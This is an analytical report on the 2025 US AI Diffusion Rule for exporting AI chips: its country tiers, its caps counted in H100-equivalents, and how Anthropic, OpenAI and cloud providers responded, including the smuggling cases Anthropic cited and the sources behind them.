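# How AI developers and cloud providers responded to the Biden AI Diffusion Rule

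## The rule's country tiers, chip limits and timetable

The Diffusion Rule was a US regulation that limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, published it on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It sorted countries into three groups, commonly called tiers. Close allies could buy almost freely, a large middle group could buy limited amounts, and countries such as China could buy almost nothing.

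Among American companies, AI developers and cloud providers had the most at stake. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models on many thousands of these chips at a time. Cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle install the chips in data centres around the world and rent out the computing power. Google does both. Anthropic asked the government to keep the rule and tighten it, Oracle attacked its whole design, and the others objected to particular limits or burdens, or wanted more countries in the favoured group. Much of the disagreement was about details of the text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which fills 41 pages of the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of regulations.

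### From controls on China to a worldwide licence

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending a listed product abroad. BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications. Under a "presumption of approval", the applicant can expect a licence unless officials find a reason to refuse; a "presumption of denial" is the reverse. The controls still apply after a product leaves the country, so a foreign buyer may also need a licence to resell it across a border. They also cover some goods made abroad with American technology or software, which is how BIS can control Nvidia's AI chips even though they are made in Taiwan.

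The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first controlled AI chips in October 2022 to target China. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to other countries of concern and to companies with a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever those companies took delivery. In October 2024 BIS began letting data centres in some of the restricted countries apply to become "validated end users". Suppliers could then ship to an approved data centre without a new licence each time.

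These earlier controls were based on the judgement that even a small number of advanced chips could help a hostile military or intelligence service. The Diffusion Rule added a concern about large numbers of chips in countries that were not hostile. Before it, an American company could ship any quantity of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, to a Polish or Brazilian buyer without a licence. Under the rule, BIS required a licence to export the top class of AI chip to any country, but wrote exceptions that covered most of the trade.

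### Who was in which tier

Tier 1 is the rule's list of destinations eligible for a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. It has the United States and 18 others: the United Kingdom, Norway and ten members of the European Union (France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland), along with Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A company in one of these places could buy any number of chips without a licence if it signed a one-time certificate. By signing, it promised not to pass the chips to companies from outside Tier 1, and not to rent such companies enough computing power to train a frontier model, meaning one of the largest and most capable models of its day.

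The exception depended on where a company and its ultimate parent were headquartered, not just on the buyer's location, so the German subsidiary of an Indian firm could not use it.

Tier 3 consists of Macau and the countries in "Country Group D:5", the US list of arms-embargoed states, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS left the strict rules for them unchanged.

Tier 2 covered all other countries, about 120 according to *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation. It included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and 16 of the European Union's 27 members, among them Poland. (Ten other members were in Tier 1, and Cyprus is on the D:5 list.) BIS gave two tests for Tier 1. The government had to have taken measures against diversion, which means passing legally exported chips,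 or remote use of them, to a barred buyer. The country also had to have an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use AI in the common interest of the United States and its allies. The preamble contains no country-by-country findings, so it is unclear which test Poland or Switzerland failed.

### How 790 million became 50,000 chips

BIS wrote every quantity in the rule in units of "total processing performance", or TPP. The control list's definition multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The multiplication by bits stops a chip from looking faster merely because it handles shorter numbers. For the H100, Nvidia's specifications imply about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, leaving aside a shortcut for sparse data that the definition ignores:

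1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

BIS names no chip in the preamble, but its own figures confirm the divisor. The limits it set for approved companies, which run from 633,000,000 to 5,064,000,000 TPP, are all exact multiples of 15,825, and the multiples are round numbers: 40,000 at the bottom and 320,000 at the top. Its staff evidently began with a count of H100s and multiplied. Dividing the two best-known limits by the same figure gives:

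- Low-volume exception: 26,900,000 ÷ 15,825 ≈ 1,700 H100s
- Country cap: 790,000,000 ÷ 15,825 ≈ 49,900 H100s, usually rounded to 50,000

These figures are in H100-equivalents, which measure computing power rather than the number of chips. Nvidia's B200, which was reaching customers as the rule came out, has a TPP of about 36,000, so a country buying only B200s would have reached its cap at roughly 22,000 chips. The same cap would have covered fewer chips as they became more powerful.

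### The routes open to a Tier 2 buyer

Under the low-volume exception, any one buyer could receive up to 1,700 H100-equivalents per calendar year without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) sets out the conditions. The exporter had to ship directly to the owner of the chips, not through a distributor, and had to send BIS the buyer's certificate that it was still under the limit. Shipments of about 200 H100-equivalents or more required advance notice. The limit applied to the buyer's ultimate parent company, so a firm could not multiply its allowance by setting up subsidiaries. A Tier 1 cloud company could count the chips it bought against the allowance of a different firm that would operate them.

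BIS counted only the chips it had licensed towards a country's cap, so these small orders did not count. Ten unrelated companies in one country could together have imported 17,000 H100-equivalents a year without using any of the national allowance.

Larger orders needed a licence and were subject to a country cap. BIS would presume approval until a country reached 790 million TPP and would then refuse further applications. The cap was a single total for 2025 to 2027, and it was the same for every country subject to it. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count, and chips that broke or left the country were subtracted from the total.

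Two clauses in the licensing text overlapped in a way that mattered to American cloud companies. One gave any applicant based in Tier 1 a presumption of approval, and the other applied the cap to any shipment into a Tier 2 country. An American firm without validated status that wanted to build in Malaysia fell under both. The Bureau of Industry and Security's question-and-answer web page, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, suggests the stricter reading, under which chips licensed to a company without validated status count against the host country's cap.

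A country could raise its cap by up to 100 per cent, to about 100,000 H100-equivalents, under a government-to-government agreement in which it assured the United States that it would protect the chips. BIS published a list for such countries, but the list had no entries. A company applying for a licence above the cap could name foreign officials for BIS to approach.

**National validated end user status (NVEU).** A data centre owner who passed a security review could get an allowance of its own, separate from the country's. The status held for one country at a time, and several companies could hold it in the same country, each with a full allowance. It was designed for companies from Tier 2, though firms from Tier 1 could apply as well. The allowance was a running total that rose on a fixed schedule:

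| Period | Limit per company, per country (TPP) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
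| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

By 2027, a single company with validated status could have held more than six times the 50,000 chips that its whole country could import under the default cap. BIS intended the cap partly as pressure, and wrote in the rule's preamble that the allocations would encourage companies to qualify for validated status. How many chips a Tier 2 country could import would therefore have depended on how readily BIS granted that status. This was never tested, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records.

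The rule also left some doubt about who could apply. One paragraph of the guidelines makes a company eligible only if its government has an arrangement with the United States, so a company could meet every other requirement and still have to wait for its government to reach one. The regulation itself states only that the US *may* seek assurances before it approves an application.

**Universal validated end user status (UVEU).** A Tier 2 customer could also rent computing power from a foreign cloud, and this last route governed how much of it the cloud could install nearby. A company based in Tier 1 could get a single approval to build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3. BIS undertook to decide complete applications within 30 days "as appropriate", and asked for 180 days' notice before chips went to a new site. These companies faced no fixed number of chips. They faced limits on where their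 computing power could sit, as shares of everything that they, their parents and their subsidiaries owned:

- no more than 25 per cent outside Tier 1
- no more than 7 per cent in any one Tier 2 country
- for a US company, no more than 50 per cent outside the United States, and therefore at least half at home

A US cloud company with a million H100-equivalents had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could put up to 250,000 in Tier 2 countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, so it had to build in at least four to use the full 250,000. A company a tenth the size could put only 7,000 in one country, so the limits affected large and small clouds differently.

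### What validated companies had to promise

Both kinds of validated status came with security conditions. An approved data centre had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and have an outside assessor attest to this every year. Its server rooms could have no windows, and it needed round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The company had to vet staff for ties to Tier 3 governments, rid its supply chain of advanced chips and networking equipment from Tier 3 companies, and report twice a year on where its chips were. Applicants for national status also had to list their current and potential customers and show how they could verify that chips had not left the country. BIS suggested doing this by timing signals from nearby secure servers.

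One condition concerned the use of the chips more than their security. Without permission from BIS, a validated company could not train a frontier model outside Tier 1, or rent out computing power for a company from outside Tier 1 to train one. It could still run finished models for customers anywhere. A large American data centre in a Tier 2 country could therefore have served the best models to local customers, but nobody could have used it to train a rival model without BIS's permission.

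### The control on model weights

The rule also required a licence to export model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. The requirement covered only "closed" models, whose developers do not publish the weights, trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. BIS would presume denial of licences for recipients based outside Tier 1. Companies based in Tier 1 could store such weights anywhere outside Tier 3 if the site met the security conditions. The rule also exempted any closed model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best published model, so the threshold could rise as published models improved. BIS put no new restriction on using a model over the internet, as nearly all customers do. The companies' dispute with the government was mostly about chips.

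### The government's reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the rule by citing intelligence and homeland security assessments that advanced AI could make it easier for non-experts to develop chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. BIS focused on the large chip clusters used to train the models, because they are in known places and are easier for a government to control than software, which is easily copied. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips running together for months, and leading developers planned far larger clusters by the end of the decade. BIS reasoned that if large clusters were located only where theft and diversion were unlikely, the models trained on them would be easier to keep from China and others.

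That explains the security rules for big data centres, but BIS justified the worldwide licence requirement by the risk of diversion. Open-source reporting had identified Chinese companies that bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries in countries where no licence was needed. If BIS restricted exports to only some countries, buyers could move to another. BIS also held that some risk remained even with a trusted company in an allied country.

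BIS also gave two reasons against a blanket restriction. It expected foreign companies to find uses for AI that American ones would not, but only if they had enough chips. It also thought American developers might need large clusters abroad, so a blanket restriction could damage the technological lead it was supposed to protect. The tiers, exceptions and rising allowances were the compromise. BIS set the NVEU allowances at roughly the size of a frontier cluster 12 months earlier, which would give the United States time to study each generation of models before the means to build it spread.

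The argument is coherent, but readers have to take several of its numbers on trust. BIS said it based the allowances on an "extensive analysis" of cluster sizes and growth, which it did not publish. It gave no comparable explanation for the 790 million cap or for the 25, 7 and 50 per cent shares. It estimated the burden at 800 additional filings and gave no figure for lost sales. Companies that disputed the limits had little to check them against, which is one reason their own factual claims matter so much.

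### Dates, and the two places where companies spoke

BIS issued the Diffusion Rule as an "interim final rule", a form that takes effect first and invites comments afterwards. Export control law exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposal and hear objections before acting. The sequence ran as follows:

- 13 January 2025: BIS released the text, and the rule took legal effect
- 15 January 2025: publication in the Federal Register
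- 15 May 2025: companies had to start complying with most provisions; comments closed
- 15 January 2026: compliance date for the requirements on site security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting

Almost all of the four months between the rule's publication and its compliance date fell under President Trump, whose officials had not written the rule and could drop it. During that time, companies were arguing over a rule that was already law but that few of them had to follow yet.

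AI developers and cloud providers had two formal channels for responding to the rule. The first was the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) docket, the public file of comments on the rule, where a company could ask for changes to particular paragraphs and the agency that drafted them would read the request. The Federal Register's record of the rule showed 67 comments in mid-May 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Commenters could keep confidential business information out of the public file if they also submitted a public version, so the file may not contain everything BIS learned about a company's plans.

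The second channel ran through the White House science office, not BIS. Early in 2025 the office asked the public for advice on an AI Action Plan, the new administration's general programme for AI, and the companies replied in March. These Action Plan submissions dealt with chip exports alongside energy, copyright, government purchasing and other topics. Their readers could abandon the rule, so a company had good reason to describe the policy it wanted in broad terms and leave the drafting for later. A short passage on exports is therefore weak evidence that the company cared little about them. Neither channel covers the start of the argument, because Oracle first attacked the rule in December 2024, before BIS had published anything to comment on.

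## Anthropic's case for keeping the rule and tightening it

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, answered the White House science office on 6 March 2025 and filed a comment with BIS on 29 April, about two weeks before companies had to start complying. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) asked the Trump administration to keep the rule, strengthen it and leave its deadlines unchanged.

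### From a 2027 forecast to a worldwide licence

Anthropic began by predicting "powerful AI" as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It used the term for systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer as an office worker does, and work on one task for days or weeks with little supervision. It believed the first country to build such systems would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Elsewhere in the comment, it put powerful AI 18 to 36 months away, or as late as April 2028.

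Anthropic's argument about computing power relied on "scaling laws", the finding that a model's performance improves predictably with its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. The company cited an estimate that the computing power behind notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010. If that pattern held, a country short of chips would fall behind even with excellent engineers.

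Anthropic then argued that China was short of chips. It quoted Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who called the chip embargo his company's main constraint and said Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power for the same results. It also cited the research group Epoch AI, which found that since late 2021 American labs had increased their training computing power about fivefold a year and Chinese labs about threefold. At those rates, the gap would grow more than fourfold in three years.

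This is weaker evidence that export controls worked than it appears to be. The controls began in October 2022, so they cannot have caused a slowdown that began in late 2021, although they may have prolonged it. Liang's factor of two to four seems to describe how efficiently Chinese labs used their chips and data, not how many chips they could buy.

Finally, Anthropic argued that controls would achieve most if they took effect immediately, because Chinese chips were inferior for now. It also expected American chips to keep improving while buyers under the controls stayed at a fixed technical threshold, so that by 2027 training a model on permitted chips could cost ten times as much as on the newest ones. The tenfold estimate came from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It must assume faster progress than Anthropic did, or a gap at the outset, because Anthropic's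 figure of a doubling every two years gives a factor of only five or six between late 2022 and 2027.

Anthropic's case depends heavily on its forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. If it were 15 years away, Chinese chipmakers would have time to catch up, and early controls might only make them do so faster. Anthropic did not discuss that possibility.

Most of this argument supports the existing controls on China, which the Diffusion Rule left unchanged. To justify a worldwide licence requirement, Anthropic needed to show that Chinese companies were obtaining chips through third countries. It argued that they set up shell companies there faster than American officials could respond, and it listed smuggling cases. Separately, it argued that the caps would stop data centres from moving abroad.

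### Three requests, one of them partly a loosening

Anthropic asked the administration to consider letting countries with strong data centre security and export controls "move tiers" and obtain more chips. It suggested that Tier 2 countries could qualify by signing agreements with the United States to prevent smuggling. Under the rule, a country could already double its cap by signing such an agreement, but moving up to Tier 1 would have removed the cap. Anthropic did not say which countries might qualify or how many more chips they should get.

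The same request included a restriction. Before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 chips from American companies, a country at high risk of smuggling would have to sign an agreement with three obligations:

- align its export controls with those of the United States
- take security measures against chip smuggling and against remote use of the chips from China
- stop its companies from working with the Chinese military

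This could have affected American cloud companies as well as foreign ones. Under the rule, validation alone allowed a large enough American company to put more than 50,000 chips in one Tier 2 country, but under Anthropic's proposal it might have had to wait for the host government to sign. The wording doesn't make clear whether the 50,000 applied to each data centre or to the whole country.

Anthropic wanted a lower threshold for the low-volume exception so that BIS would review more orders. It valued an order of 1,700 H100s at about $40 million and pointed out that such orders did not count towards the country cap. It did not propose a new threshold. It wanted the four agencies on the End-User Review Committee, which approves validated end users, to choose one after weighing the smuggling risk against the needs of ordinary trade.

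Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a summary the company posted the day after its comment, describes the loophole as repeated purchases just under the limit. A single buyer could not get around the 1,700 limit by placing many orders, because it was a yearly total for the buyer's whole corporate group. A smuggler would have needed several companies with no visible common parent, each willing to sign a false certificate. That was possible, and such shell companies were Anthropic's main worry.

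Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, reported that Anthropic wanted tighter limits on how many H100s Tier 2 countries could import. Anthropic never asked BIS to lower the country cap itself. But a lower licensing threshold would have required licences for more orders, and those orders would have counted towards the cap, so a country's total imports could still have fallen.

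Anthropic asked for more funding for BIS, along with more analysts and monitoring, but gave no amount. This follows from its request for a lower threshold, which would have given BIS more applications to review.

### Why Anthropic opposed a pause

Anthropic accepted that the new administration might rewrite the rule, but asked officials to keep the existing version and its compliance dates in force while they did so. It argued that a pause would give Chinese companies time to stockpile chips through third countries, and that even a stricter replacement could not recover chips that had already arrived.

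Anthropic's best evidence concerned the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for sale in China under the earlier controls. Chinese companies received about a million H20s, worth $12 billion, in 2024. They ordered another 1.3 million, worth $16 billion, before the US government restricted the chip in April 2025. Anthropic also noted that China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose by 46 per cent in 2023, to $27.4 billion, as governments tightened restrictions on that trade.

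In both examples, Chinese companies bought heavily when they expected a ban, but they were openly buying goods that suppliers could still sell to China. BIS had already blocked direct sales of the H100 there, so anyone rushing to buy it before 15 May 2025 would have had to go through other countries. Anthropic said Chinese firms were already stockpiling ahead of that date, but it gave no figure or source.

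The argument is plausible even without one. Until the compliance date, a shell company in Malaysia that concealed its Chinese owner could order any number of H100s, and its supplier would not need a licence. A pause would have kept this possible for longer.

### What changed between January and April

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made the same forecast in late January 2025, but with a different view of smuggling. DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at lower cost, and some observers took it as proof that the controls had failed. Amodei disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and thought making it would take millions of chips. If China could get millions, it would have such systems too, and might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and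 industry into military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a time.

Amodei did not think smuggling could supply that many. He wrote that smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but hardly $10 billion, and that a million chips might be hard to move physically. A smuggler using the low-volume exception would have needed about 30 apparently unrelated buyers to obtain 50,000 H100s in one year, and nearly 600 to obtain a million. Amodei did not discuss the rule's tiers or caps, but his reasoning supports licences for large orders more than it supports a lower threshold for small ones.

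Amodei's view of DeepSeek also differed from the one in Anthropic's later comment. In January he wrote that the company was not substantially shorter of resources than American developers, and that the controls were not the main reason for its innovations. By April, Anthropic was using DeepSeek as its leading example of a company held back by a lack of chips. The two accounts do not directly contradict each other, because Amodei expected the gap to widen greatly with the next generation of clusters. But the April comment does not mention his earlier assessment of DeepSeek's resources.

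In its March submission to the White House science office, Anthropic (2025) turned the general case for controls into specific requests. The April comment reused much of that text, with some changes:

| Subject | March submission | April comment |
|---|---|---|
| The rule as a whole | A "foundation" for further policy, with no request to keep it | Keep it, with no pause and no change to deadlines |
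| Government agreements | A condition for high-risk countries hosting more than 50,000 chips | The same condition, and also a way for Tier 2 countries to earn more chips |
| Orders up to 1,700 H100s | Lower the threshold | The same request in almost the same words |
| BIS enforcement | More funding | More funding, analysis and monitoring |
| H20 chips | Control them | Praise for the government's April restriction |

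Anthropic dropped its H20 request because the government had granted it. Anthropic had argued in March that the chip was worse than the H100 for initial training but very good at generating text, which developers need in bulk for reinforcement learning (a later stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error).

The change on government agreements matters more. Anthropic presented them only as an obligation in March, but by April it also presented them as a reward, without explaining why. OpenAI and Microsoft had by then publicly asked for more countries in Tier 1, and the new wording brought Anthropic somewhat closer to their position, though it still expected governments to do a lot in return.

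Anthropic also changed its explanation of why data centres might move abroad. In March it blamed a shortage of electricity and asked for faster permits, and in April it also proposed the rule's caps as a remedy.

### The smuggling cases and their sources

Anthropic described four smuggling cases, and only one of them probably involved AI chips.

Anthropic gave two examples of creative ways around export controls. In the first, smugglers hid processors in a "prosthetic baby bump". Customs officers in the Chinese city of Zhuhai had stopped a woman arriving from Macau with 202 Intel processors and nine iPhones under a fake silicone belly, as Liu reports in *Smuggler Hid Over 200 Alder Lake CPUs in Fake Silicone Belly*. The processors appeared to be ordinary desktop models popular for gaming. Tyson writes in *Hong Kong Bust Nets Half a Million Smuggled Components Worth $4 Million* that the woman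 was trying to avoid import duty.

In the second case, Hong Kong Customs (2023) found 70 graphics cards packed with about 280 kilograms of live lobsters in the boot of a car leaving the territory, and valued the whole cargo at about HK$600,000 (US$76,500). Tom's Hardware's *Smugglers Hid 70 Graphics Cards Among 617 Pounds of Live Lobster* tentatively identifies the cards as Nvidia Quadro K2200s, an entry-level model from 2014 with 4 gigabytes of memory. K2200s were selling on eBay for $45 or less, according to HotHardware's *Smuggler Tries Hiding NVIDIA GPUs With Live Lobsters*. Hong Kong has no sales tax and mainland China charges up to 13 per cent, so avoiding tax is a more likely motive than evading export controls.

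Nvidia criticised both stories on 1 May, when a spokesperson told CNBC that American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales" about large, heavy electronics travelling in baby bumps or with lobsters, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Accuses Anthropic of Spinning ‘Tall Tales’ About Chip Restrictions*. The criticism was fair in those two cases.

The third case involved chips that convert analogue signals to digital ones, not AI chips, according to the article Anthropic cited, Tom's Hardware's *Chip smuggling operation that sent 53,000 banned American chips to China*. The 53,000 American chips reached China through a South Korean company and were worth $12 million, or about $226 each. Anthropic's own figures imply about $23,500 for an H100 and $12,000 for an H20. South Korea restricted the converters' export because they could have military uses. The smuggling began in August 2020, more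 than two years before the United States controlled any AI chips. South Korea was also in Tier 1, where the country caps did not apply.

The Korean case does show that buyers' written promises can fail to stop smuggling, which would have helped Anthropic's argument. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Domestic Dealer Company Smuggling 'Semiconductor IC Chips' to China Caught by Customs*, importers had to give distributors a letter confirming the final user and a promise not to re-export. The dealer got round this by colluding with a telecoms equipment developer that ordered more chips than it needed. The Korea Times' *2 Koreans caught for suspected smuggling of US chips to China* (2024) reports that the surplus went to China in 144 air shipments disguised as samples. The Diffusion Rule relied on similar promises from Tier 1 buyers and on buyers' certificates for small Tier 2 orders.

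The fourth case, in Singapore, probably concerns AI chips, but Anthropic overstated what prosecutors had alleged. It wrote that they described a $390 million scheme to transfer servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. According to a Reuters report published by The Edge Malaysia, *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025), prosecutors accused three men of deceiving the manufacturers Dell and Super Micro about where servers would end up. The servers went to Malaysia, and Singapore's media made the link to DeepSeek. According to ThePrint's *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*, officials had said that the servers might contain Nvidia chips, but had not said whether American controls covered them.

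The Singapore case has since grown. Four companies faced charges by July 2026 (Chua, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026), and in November a fifth person received 41 charges in connection with 917 servers (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026). Of the four cases, only this one fits the rule well, because Singapore and Malaysia were both in Tier 2. At Anthropic's price, $390 million would buy at most 16,600 H100s, nearly ten times one buyer's annual allowance under the low-volume exception. Even with the threshold at 1,700, sales on that scale would have needed licences unless the buyers had split them among about ten unrelated companies.

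Anthropic also cited an article in The Information, a technology news site, about smuggling networks that handled Nvidia AI chips in deals of more than $100 million. The U.S. Department of Justice has since provided firmer evidence. It announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. In a separate case, it alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and helped to repackage servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. That sum is between the $1 billion that Amodei thought smugglers could hide and the $10 billion he thought they would struggle to hide.

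## OpenAI's proposal to keep three tiers and enlarge the first

OpenAI responded to the White House science office on 13 March 2025, a week after Anthropic, with a 15-page letter from Chris Lehane, its vice president for global affairs. About three pages covered export controls. Lehane (2025) accepted the Diffusion Rule's three tiers but asked the government to change the membership criteria so that more countries would be in Tier 1. While Anthropic worried mainly about chips reaching China through third countries, OpenAI worried more that those countries would build their AI on Chinese technology.

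### Countries as a market

OpenAI proposed that the US government sort countries the way a company sorts potential customers. A company often starts with its "total addressable market", everyone who could conceivably buy the product, and then estimates the "serviceable" part, the customers it can realistically win. Lehane defined the total market as the whole world except China and its few allies, and the serviceable market as the countries that would prefer to build AI on "democratic rails", which in practice meant largely American technology. He wanted the government to get as many of those countries as possible to commit.

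BIS limited Tier 2 as a precaution, but OpenAI thought the limit turned away willing customers. Lehane wrote of "winning diffusion", whereas BIS had used "diffusion" to mean a spread of technology that it wanted to supervise and stagger.

Lehane did not estimate the size of either market or explain how officials would find out what a country preferred. Some governments might want American chips and Chinese models, or some of each. OpenAI later dismissed that possibility in a December 2025 comment to the Commerce Department on a different programme, writing that every country would end up with either the American or the Chinese "stack" (the full set of chips, data centres and models), according to Washington Technology's *Industry calls for US leadership in AI as a democratic imperative* (2025).

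### The new tests for membership

Tier 2 was the Diffusion Rule's default group. OpenAI wanted to reserve it for countries with a bad record:

- Tier 1: American allies, and other countries that commit to "democratic AI principles" and present a relatively low risk of diversion
- Tier 2: only countries with a history of failing to keep controlled chips or other American technology out of Tier 3
- Tier 3: China and a small group of countries aligned with its Communist Party

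OpenAI's diversion test for Tier 1 was close to one the Bureau of Industry and Security had used. OpenAI replaced the Bureau's other test, whether a country had a suitable AI "ecosystem", with a commitment by the country's government. This gave governments more control over their own tier, because they can make a commitment more quickly than they can change an ecosystem.

The principles came from OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025), a policy paper dated 13 January, the day BIS released the rule. There are three:

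- a free market with fair competition
- freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools as they see fit, in exchange for following common-sense safety standards
- no government use of AI to amass power, control citizens, or threaten or coerce other states

In January, OpenAI presented these as American values that should guide American rules on AI. It also wanted the government to let companies share their best models with "allies and partner nations". By March, it was proposing that a foreign country's access to chips depend on the same principles.

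None of the three mentions elections, courts or a free press. A monarchy could satisfy the first two by not interfering with AI companies and their customers. The third would be harder for many governments to satisfy, though it covers only what they do with AI. OpenAI's comment of December 2025 was no more precise. It described democratic AI as "built and distributed to benefit everyone", which a licensing officer would struggle to apply.

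Lehane expected the US government to set out the principles but did not name an agency to judge whether a country had committed to them. He was also unclear about what counted as a commitment. In one passage, countries would commit to deploying AI in line with the principles, which a government could do by signing a document. In the definition of Tier 1, they would commit "by deploying AI systems" in ways that gave their citizens more freedom. Officials could judge this second kind of commitment only after watching a country use AI for some time, and the country might need the chips before it could deploy those systems.

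There are also gaps between the tiers. A country that has no record of diversion but declines to commit to the principles does not qualify for Tier 1 unless it is an American ally. It does not fit Tier 2, which is for countries with a record of diversion, or Tier 3, because it is not aligned with China.

Lehane defined Tier 3 in two ways that do not match. He first limited it to China and countries aligned with its Communist Party, but two pages later he included every country under a US arms embargo. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists Haiti, Somalia and the Central African Republic among the embargoed countries. Haiti fits the first definition poorly, since it has diplomatic relations with Taiwan.

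Lehane did not say how much diversion counts as a "history". If the 53,000 converter chips that a Korean company sent to China are enough, South Korea has one. So does the United States, where the owner of a Houston company pleaded guilty in the $160 million smuggling case. OpenAI surely did not mean to put either country in Tier 2, and its separate provision for allies would keep South Korea out. But under that provision, two countries with the same smuggling record could end up in different tiers because only one was a U.S. ally.

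OpenAI's proposal would have given officials a lot to decide. It also called for them to run a transparent process for promoting countries to Tier 1 and to help Tier 2 governments improve their security. Most of the Action Plan submissions that Just Security reviewed called for a stronger BIS, for example through more funding, but OpenAI's did not ask for more money or staff for it.

### What would loosen and what would tighten

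The proposal was looser than the Diffusion Rule on quantities but stricter in several other ways. Lehane phrased many of the additions as things the government "could" do, so they read more as options than as firm requests.

| Subject | Diffusion Rule | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Country caps | About 50,000 H100-equivalents for each Tier 2 country | None in an enlarged Tier 1 |
| Data centres in Tier 1 | A one-time certificate covering resale and rental | Possible bans on Chinese equipment, corporate control from Tier 1, and controls on cybersecurity, staff and model weights |
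| Large data centres in Tier 2 | Allowances for approved companies, with security conditions | Tier 1's security requirements, plus extra governance controls and technical protections, with no stated allowance |
| Huawei chips | Approved companies had to remove advanced Chinese chips from their supply chains | Coordinated bans around the world |
| Model weights | A licence for the most powerful closed models | Controls, "if any", that also help American models to spread |
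| Chips for Tier 3 | Existing controls | Existing controls, possibly extended to more chips and components |

Lehane asked the government to "eliminate country caps on compute" as part of its policy for Tier 1. The caps never applied to Tier 1, so the request mattered only for countries that moved up from Tier 2. For them, the effect could have been large. Under the rule, an American cloud company with universal validated status and a million H100-equivalents could put at most 70,000 of them in Poland. If Poland joined Tier 1 and BIS changed nothing else, the company would still have to keep half in the United States, but it could put up to 500,000 in Poland if it had none in other foreign countries.

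It is less clear what OpenAI wanted for the caps in Tier 2. Lehane introduced his measures for expanding sales there with the words "in addition to the steps above", and one of those steps was ending the caps. Read literally, the proposal would abolish the caps everywhere outside Tier 3. But he also wanted stronger controls on exports to Tier 2, and he may not have noticed that "the steps above" included ending the caps.

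The security requirements could have been a new burden for existing Tier 1 countries. A German company could buy any number of chips under the rule by signing the certificate. Under OpenAI's list, it might also have had to remove Chinese equipment from its data centre, avoid AI models that violated users' privacy or created security risks, and adopt new staff and cybersecurity controls. Lehane probably had DeepSeek's models in mind, since elsewhere in the letter he called DeepSeek state-controlled and a risk to its users' privacy. He gave no minimum size for the data centres, so it isn't clear whether small ones would have been exempt.

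OpenAI gave "hardware-enabled mechanisms" as an example of the protections a Tier 2 buyer would need. These are features built into chips or servers that could, for example, help verify where the hardware is or stop it from working in the wrong place. OpenAI also asked for public-private partnerships to develop and commercialise these mechanisms so that they could improve security "in the future". A buyer in 2025 might therefore have had to rely on other technical protections, which Lehane did not describe.

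OpenAI raised the possibility of extending controls on Tier 3 to chips for large-scale inference (running finished models) and reinforcement learning. That is close to Anthropic's March request to control the H20, though OpenAI did not name the chip. OpenAI went further by including the components used to make advanced AI chips and data centres. It also wanted to keep the rule's exception for private companies outside Tier 3 that develop, make or store chips, as long as they do not train models on them. BIS had created that exception to protect supply chains, and shipments under it did not count towards the caps.

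### Poland, India, the UAE and Singapore

The Diffusion Rule put all four countries in Tier 2, with the same cap and the same exceptions to it. OpenAI did not apply its test to any of them, but its definitions are specific enough that someone else could try.

Lehane wrote that Tier 1 should include American allies. Poland, a NATO member since 1999, would therefore have moved up to Tier 1 and lost its cap, however a democratic commitment was defined.

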